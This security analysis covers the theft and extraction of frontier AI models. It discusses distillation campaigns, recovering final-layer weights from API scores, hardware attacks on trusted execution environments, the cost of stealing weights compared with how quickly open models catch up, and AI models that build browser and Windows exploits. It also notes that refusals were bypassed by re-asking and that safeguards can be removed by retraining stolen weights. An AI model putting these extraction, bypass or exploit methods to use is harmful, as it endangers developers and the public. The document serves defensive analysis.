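According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, the advisory's immediate recommendations are that companies detect suspicious accounts and prompts, share what they find with cloud providers and resellers, and subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive.

Altered answers could hurt a distiller more than a ban, since a distiller who doesn't notice them will train its model on bad data. The Next Web objects that honest customers flagged by mistake would unknowingly get worse answers. Even an accurate detector could affect many of them. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 99% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 24,750 fraudulent accounts and 49,875 honest ones, so about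 two-thirds of the accounts given altered answers would be honest.

According to International Business Times UK, Anthropic said that early evidence suggested its new safeguards had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. Two hours can still be worthwhile for a large operation. The campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days, or about 53,000 every two hours, which is a third of all the exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

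Better defences at one company may also shift extraction attempts to another. People cited in the reporting on GPT-6 Astra said that the Chinese laboratories turned to OpenAI after Anthropic made Claude's reasoning harder to extract. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction, the process that condenses a long conversation. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

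Instead of querying the model themselves, distillers can buy conversations that other people have already had with it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this source harder to stop than direct campaigns. The conversations come from ordinary customers, so the developer would see nothing unusual in its logs.

### Recovering weights from answers

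A user can also calculate some of a model's weights from its outputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues calculated the weights of the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

The final layer turns the model's internal result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It computes

ℓ = Wh

where h is a list of d numbers from the earlier layers, W is the layer's matrix of weights and ℓ is the list of scores, one for each of the v tokens. A typical model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, but d is only a few thousand. However varied the questions, the score lists therefore differ in at most d independent ways.

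An attacker who collects more than d score lists and counts the independent ways in which they vary learns d, the width of the model. A standard method for factorising matrices then gives her

W′ = WG

where G is an unknown square matrix. She has the final layer except for a change of coordinates, so she can't simply connect it to the layers before it.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports that the hidden dimension, or width, of OpenAI's models was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. Their method depended on an interface that returned probabilities and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack.

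The final layer is a small part of a large model, and running the model requires all the other weights too. If a model with a trillion weights has a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, its final layer contains 2 billion weights, or 0.2% of the total.

Researchers have also extracted more information from the same scores without getting much closer to a full copy of the model. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096 and showed that customers could use the pattern of scores to check whether a provider had quietly replaced its model.

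Researchers can recover every weight of much simpler networks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this and applies it to an image-recognition network with about 1.2 million weights. One step, which would have required searching 2^256 possibilities with earlier methods, took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. But the method needs very precise outputs and the freedom to change inputs by tiny amounts, whereas a language model usually returns only text and accepts only whole tokens. Language models also use more complicated layers and can have nearly a million times as many weights.

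### Compared with a plaintext copy

The table compares what each route gives an attacker with what she would have if she had stolen the weights unencrypted.

| What the attacker has | Owner's control | Scale of use | Cost to the attacker | Ability to modify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or fraudulent account | Can log, ban and switch off | Limited per account, so large users need thousands | Low; with a stolen login, the victim pays | Prompts only |
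| Fine-tuned private version | Can also delete the version | Same as an account | Between $0.20 and about $245 in the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | Some, through training examples that the provider screens |
| Substitute model | None after the answers are collected | Limited only by the attacker's hardware | The answers, plus training a model | Complete, but it is a different and usually weaker model |
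| Final layer of the model | None, but it doesn't work alone | None | Under $20 for two small models | None |
| Plaintext copy | None | Limited only by the attacker's hardware | The theft, plus hardware to run the model | Complete |

Buying the answers needed to train a substitute model probably costs far less than developing the original. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic linked to Alibaba produced 2,000 tokens, at a price of $15 per million, the answers would cost $864,000. Charges for the text sent to the model would add to that, perhaps several times over for coding tasks that include long files. A laboratory building the substitute must also pay to train it, and it needs chips and experienced staff, which a criminal group with a stolen API key would not have.

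An attacker who wants only a few answers may gain nothing from stealing the weights, as long as the model doesn't refuse her questions and nobody is watching her account. The weights matter more to someone who wants to run the model in secret for months, or to retrain it for a purpose the owner forbids. Stolen weights would also make distillation much easier, because a thief with a plaintext copy can read the model's full output probabilities and all its hidden reasoning, and can generate as much training data as her hardware allows without anyone noticing.

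## What an attack costs and how long a stolen model stays valuable

A thief who wants her own plaintext copy of the weights must pay once to develop the attack, again for each machine she attacks, and then for computers to run the stolen model. Development usually costs the most, and she can sometimes do it years before the model she wants exists.

### What the attacks cost

Published prices for hardware attacks mostly cover equipment, such as $42 for the voltage attack on AMD's security processor and under $1,000 for TEE.fail. The researchers' time must have cost far more. If RAND's upper limit of $1 million for ten professionals working several months is a rough guide, TEE.fail's equipment would be about a thousandth of the total.

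Repeating a finished attack is cheap. The table leaves out development.

| Attack | Cost of repeating it | What one success opens |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator edits the key policy | A few minutes (estimate) | Every model whose key the policy covers |
| TEE.fail on Intel servers | About 15 minutes at the machine, by one engineer's estimate | One machine's identity |
| Voltage attack on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Under four hours to prepare a Zen 3 machine, then 13.5 to 46.5 minutes on average | One chip's identity and the memory of its virtual machines |
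| AMD microcode flaw | Administrator rights on the host | Any unpatched CPU in the affected generations |
| Opening a GPU's package | No published figure | An eighth of a model split across eight GPUs |
| Distillation | About $864,000 for 28.8 million answers (estimate) | A substitute model |

One machine's identity can be enough to get the whole model, because a simple key server sends the same key to every machine it approves.

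Anyone who could carry out these attacks could afford to run the model. RAND estimated the cost in 2024 at half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million. The UK's AI Security Institute published newer prices in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A simulated network attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are not directly comparable with RAND's because most of the tokens were probably text that the models reread, which is billed at a discount.

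A thief would pay for hardware and electricity instead. In the smuggling case against Greg Lui, 27 H100 servers cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. If each server had eight GPUs, it had 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for a trillion weights at four bits each. One such server could run a compressed copy of a very large model, but it couldn't serve millions of customers.

### Breaking one machine or a whole generation

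Attacks differ in how much of the work a thief can reuse. TEE.fail requires an interposer on every machine whose identity she wants. AMD's microcode flaw involved a secret shared by every affected CPU, so a thief who worked it out on one chip could use it on any unpatched server where she had administrator rights.

If development costs D, attacking one machine costs c, each model requires n machines and the thief steals m models, then

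cost per model = D/m + n·c

Suppose developing an attack costs $10 million, RAND's upper limit for an operation by a typical intelligence agency, and attacking each machine costs another $1,000. Stealing one model from one machine would then cost $10,001,000, and stealing five this way would cost about $2 million per model. These figures are illustrative because no one has published the development cost of an attack on a data-centre GPU.

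The time an attacker saves by reusing an attack matters more than the money. A chip generation stays in service for years, while models change much faster. The H100 dates from 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, lists six versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, released between August 2025 and April 2026. An attacker could spend 18 months learning to break a chip, practising on her own copy with a freely available model. When a developer puts a new model on the same kind of chip, the attacker needs only access to a machine running it and the time to repeat the attack.

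An attacker's preparation is wasted if the developer moves to a new generation of chips, or if the manufacturer finds and fixes the flaw she relies on. Some flaws have no fix, and the repair of AMD's microcode flaw was unfinished after 18 months. An attacker who keeps her discovery secret may have longer to use it.

A developer also increases the risk by accepting several kinds of chip. If its key server releases the same key to Intel machines, AMD machines and three generations of accelerators, an attacker can prepare an attack on whichever is easiest to break.

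### How far open models trail closed ones

A stolen model loses most of its advantage once anyone can download one that is just as good. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are less capable than the best closed ones, but several groups have found that they trail by only months.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

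AISI measured the gap for hacking skills alone. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

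The newest measurement, from October, is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the organisation's other results.

| Date | Who measured | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
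| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The tests in the table differ, so it does not show that the gap is growing. On hacking, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its own method the gap has narrowed.

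Open models may lag further than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also applies to Epoch AI's figure, the real lag would be nearly eight months. Some individual tests show almost no lag. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them.

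The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish weights. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service, and Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. In October, Epoch AI's researchers described the model as widely available, so the restriction did not last long. The best closed models also keep improving. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Capabilities Index by November, about 15 points above the best closed model in the May data.

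### When theft pays

Suppose a thief gets the weights a months after a model's release and needs s months to obtain hardware and get the model running. If an equally good free model appears L months after the release, the theft pays only if

a + s < L

The difference, L − a − s, is how long she has something that others cannot download. The examples below use an estimate of half a month for set-up.

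A three-month attack gives the thief a working copy after three and a half months. If free models lag by Epoch AI's figure of four months, the copy stays ahead of them for two weeks. For hacking, where they lag by seven months, it stays ahead for three and a half months.

An eighteen-month attack is far too slow if the attacker starts when the model comes out. She would have a working copy after 18.5 months. If open models trail closed ones by four months, anyone could by then download a model that matched the closed ones of month 14.5. The stolen model would be more than a year behind what she could download for free.

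The result changes if the attacker spent those 18 months before the release preparing a break of the whole chip generation. She then needs only, say, half a month to get access to a machine.

| Lag of free models | Three-month attack | Eighteen-month attack begun at release | Eighteen-month attack prepared before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Ahead for 0.5 months | 14.5 months too late | Ahead for 3 months |
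| 7 months | Ahead for 3.5 months | 11.5 months too late | Ahead for 6 months |
| 8 months | Ahead for 4.5 months | 10.5 months too late | Ahead for 7 months |

A stolen model stays valuable for longer if the attacker takes it before its release, while the developer is still testing it. Axios reports that some American companies are slowing releases because of security risks, which lengthens the period before release.

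The lags are averages over past models, and an unusually large advance may take longer to match. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

### What the condition leaves out

#### A commercial lead

A thief who wants a commercial or strategic lead needs the stolen model to stay ahead of the free models for long enough to use that lead. Two weeks is hardly enough time to build a product, but it may be enough for a rival laboratory to generate training data from the model.

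A closed model can also lose customers before any open model matches it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. A company willing to use an open model gains little from stealing a slightly better closed one.

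Stealing a model also saves less money as training gets cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued and nothing else changed, a training run that cost $78 million would cost about $16 million eighteen months later.

But weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them, and a rival could use those methods in its own next model long after the stolen one is out of date. The condition therefore understates what a laboratory with good engineers can get from an old model. It is fairly accurate for a criminal group that only wants to run the model.

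#### Misuse

A dangerous model stays dangerous as it ages. If it can give detailed help with a biological weapon, it can still do so after its developer has released three better versions. The theft stops adding risk only when people can freely get the same capability elsewhere, and by then anyone who can download a model could pose the same danger.

Hacking is a partial exception, because defenders can fix the flaws a model can find. AISI treats the lag of open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before attackers have anything similar. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* includes a summary of a paper on 13 large American companies that got early access to Mythos Preview. Each month, they disclosed about 36 more flaws per company than the paper's comparison with Chinese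 firms would predict, or about 470 more across all 13. Compared with other large non-Chinese companies, the gain was only about a third as big. If a thief had the same model three months before a free equivalent was available, defenders would lose three months of preparation time.

The lag also has to be measured separately for each danger. AISI tested only hacking and says its results do not carry over to other abilities. An open model might match a stolen one at programming within four months but lack its knowledge of pathogens for years, perhaps because its developer removed that material from the training data. The stolen model would then have almost no commercial value but would still be dangerous.

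AISI had little trouble with the safeguards on the open models it tested. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI got it to comply by asking again a few times. A thief with stolen weights could remove the safeguards by retraining the model, as people can with an open model.

### Is delay enough?

Hardware-locked encryption can still be useful even if every attack in this comparison works, because it only has to delay the thief. If free models catch up within four to seven months, a lock that holds for a year protects the developer's lead, even if a government laboratory could break the chip within ten years.

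A thief can copy the encrypted file now and wait for the key to leak. This matters little if the developer only wants to protect its commercial lead, because a thief who opens the file in three years will have a three-year-old model. But the threat is serious if the model has a dangerous ability that nobody has published, since that ability may still be rare when the key leaks.

The encryption on Intel's fused SGX key held for about 19 months, longer than any of the measured lags. That would still have been too short for a model whose most dangerous ability no open developer had matched.

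Delay is also a poor defence against an attacker who has already broken the security of a whole generation of chips. The first theft may take 18 months to prepare, but stealing later models that run on the same chips takes only as long as getting access to a machine. The developer should therefore plan for the possibility that a model could be stolen within days of its release.

A developer can shorten the time a stolen encrypted model stays valuable by destroying every copy of the key when it retires the model, but the developer can then never run or study that model again.

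### AI and the time needed to develop an attack

The three-month attack may become much shorter. The best evidence comes from software, where AI systems in 2026 used published fixes to build working attacks within days.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes changes to the browser's code before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked out from those changes which flaws Mozilla had fixed, and wrote attacks on the version people were still using. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on their computer. The computing cost about $1,000.

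*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the test, adds that the attacks worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and that each took 12 to 48 hours to develop. Each attack also needed an unpublished flaw to escape the browser's protected process. GLM-5.3 found that flaw anew every time, so it was not only copying from the fixes. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 had been spent.

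Anthropic ran a similar test with Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built complete attacks from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Anthropic says a shortage of expertise in reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works from its finished form) used to slow this work, and that this obstacle has largely gone.

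The Windows result is the closest to the case of a weight server because NVIDIA's firmware is also mostly closed. If AI can compare an old and a new version of closed firmware and find the flaw the update fixed, an attacker could have a working attack within days. Operators often take months to install such updates. A key server that rejects old versions as soon as a fix appears would limit the damage, but it would also shut out legitimate machines that have not yet been updated.

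If AI cut a three-month software attack to two days, the thief in the earlier example would have a working copy in just over two weeks. If free models lag the stolen one by four months, she would be ahead of them for more than three months instead of two weeks.

Inference software may be an easier target than a browser. Mozilla and Google have large security teams, whereas the SGLang project did not reply to a set of reported flaws for more than six weeks. Nobody has published a test of GLM-5.3 or Mythos Preview against an inference server in a trusted execution environment, so any estimate of how much easier it would be is a guess.

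Attacks on whole networks have also become cheap. Mediafax, drawing on a WIRED story, reports that the testing company Vals had AI models break into simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, met about 81% of the objectives, and DeepSeek's open model met 73%. In a harder scenario, where the models had to get from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek's scored 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. AISI notes that its own simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, as real companies do, so success rates in the real world are probably lower.

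These tools are already in use outside tests. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert reconsidered the danger of open models after a wave of critical flaws in October 2026 that some people call "Black October". Such a wave is ambiguous evidence, because defenders with the same tools report flaws too. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a dramatic change over a few months and credits better models and better ways of directing them.

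All these tests involved software, and none had an AI system fit an interposer, glitch a chip's voltage or open a GPU's package. AI could plausibly speed up parts of that work, such as analysing recorded signals or reading firmware for weaknesses, but a thief would still have to buy the hardware, practise on it and get somebody into the building.
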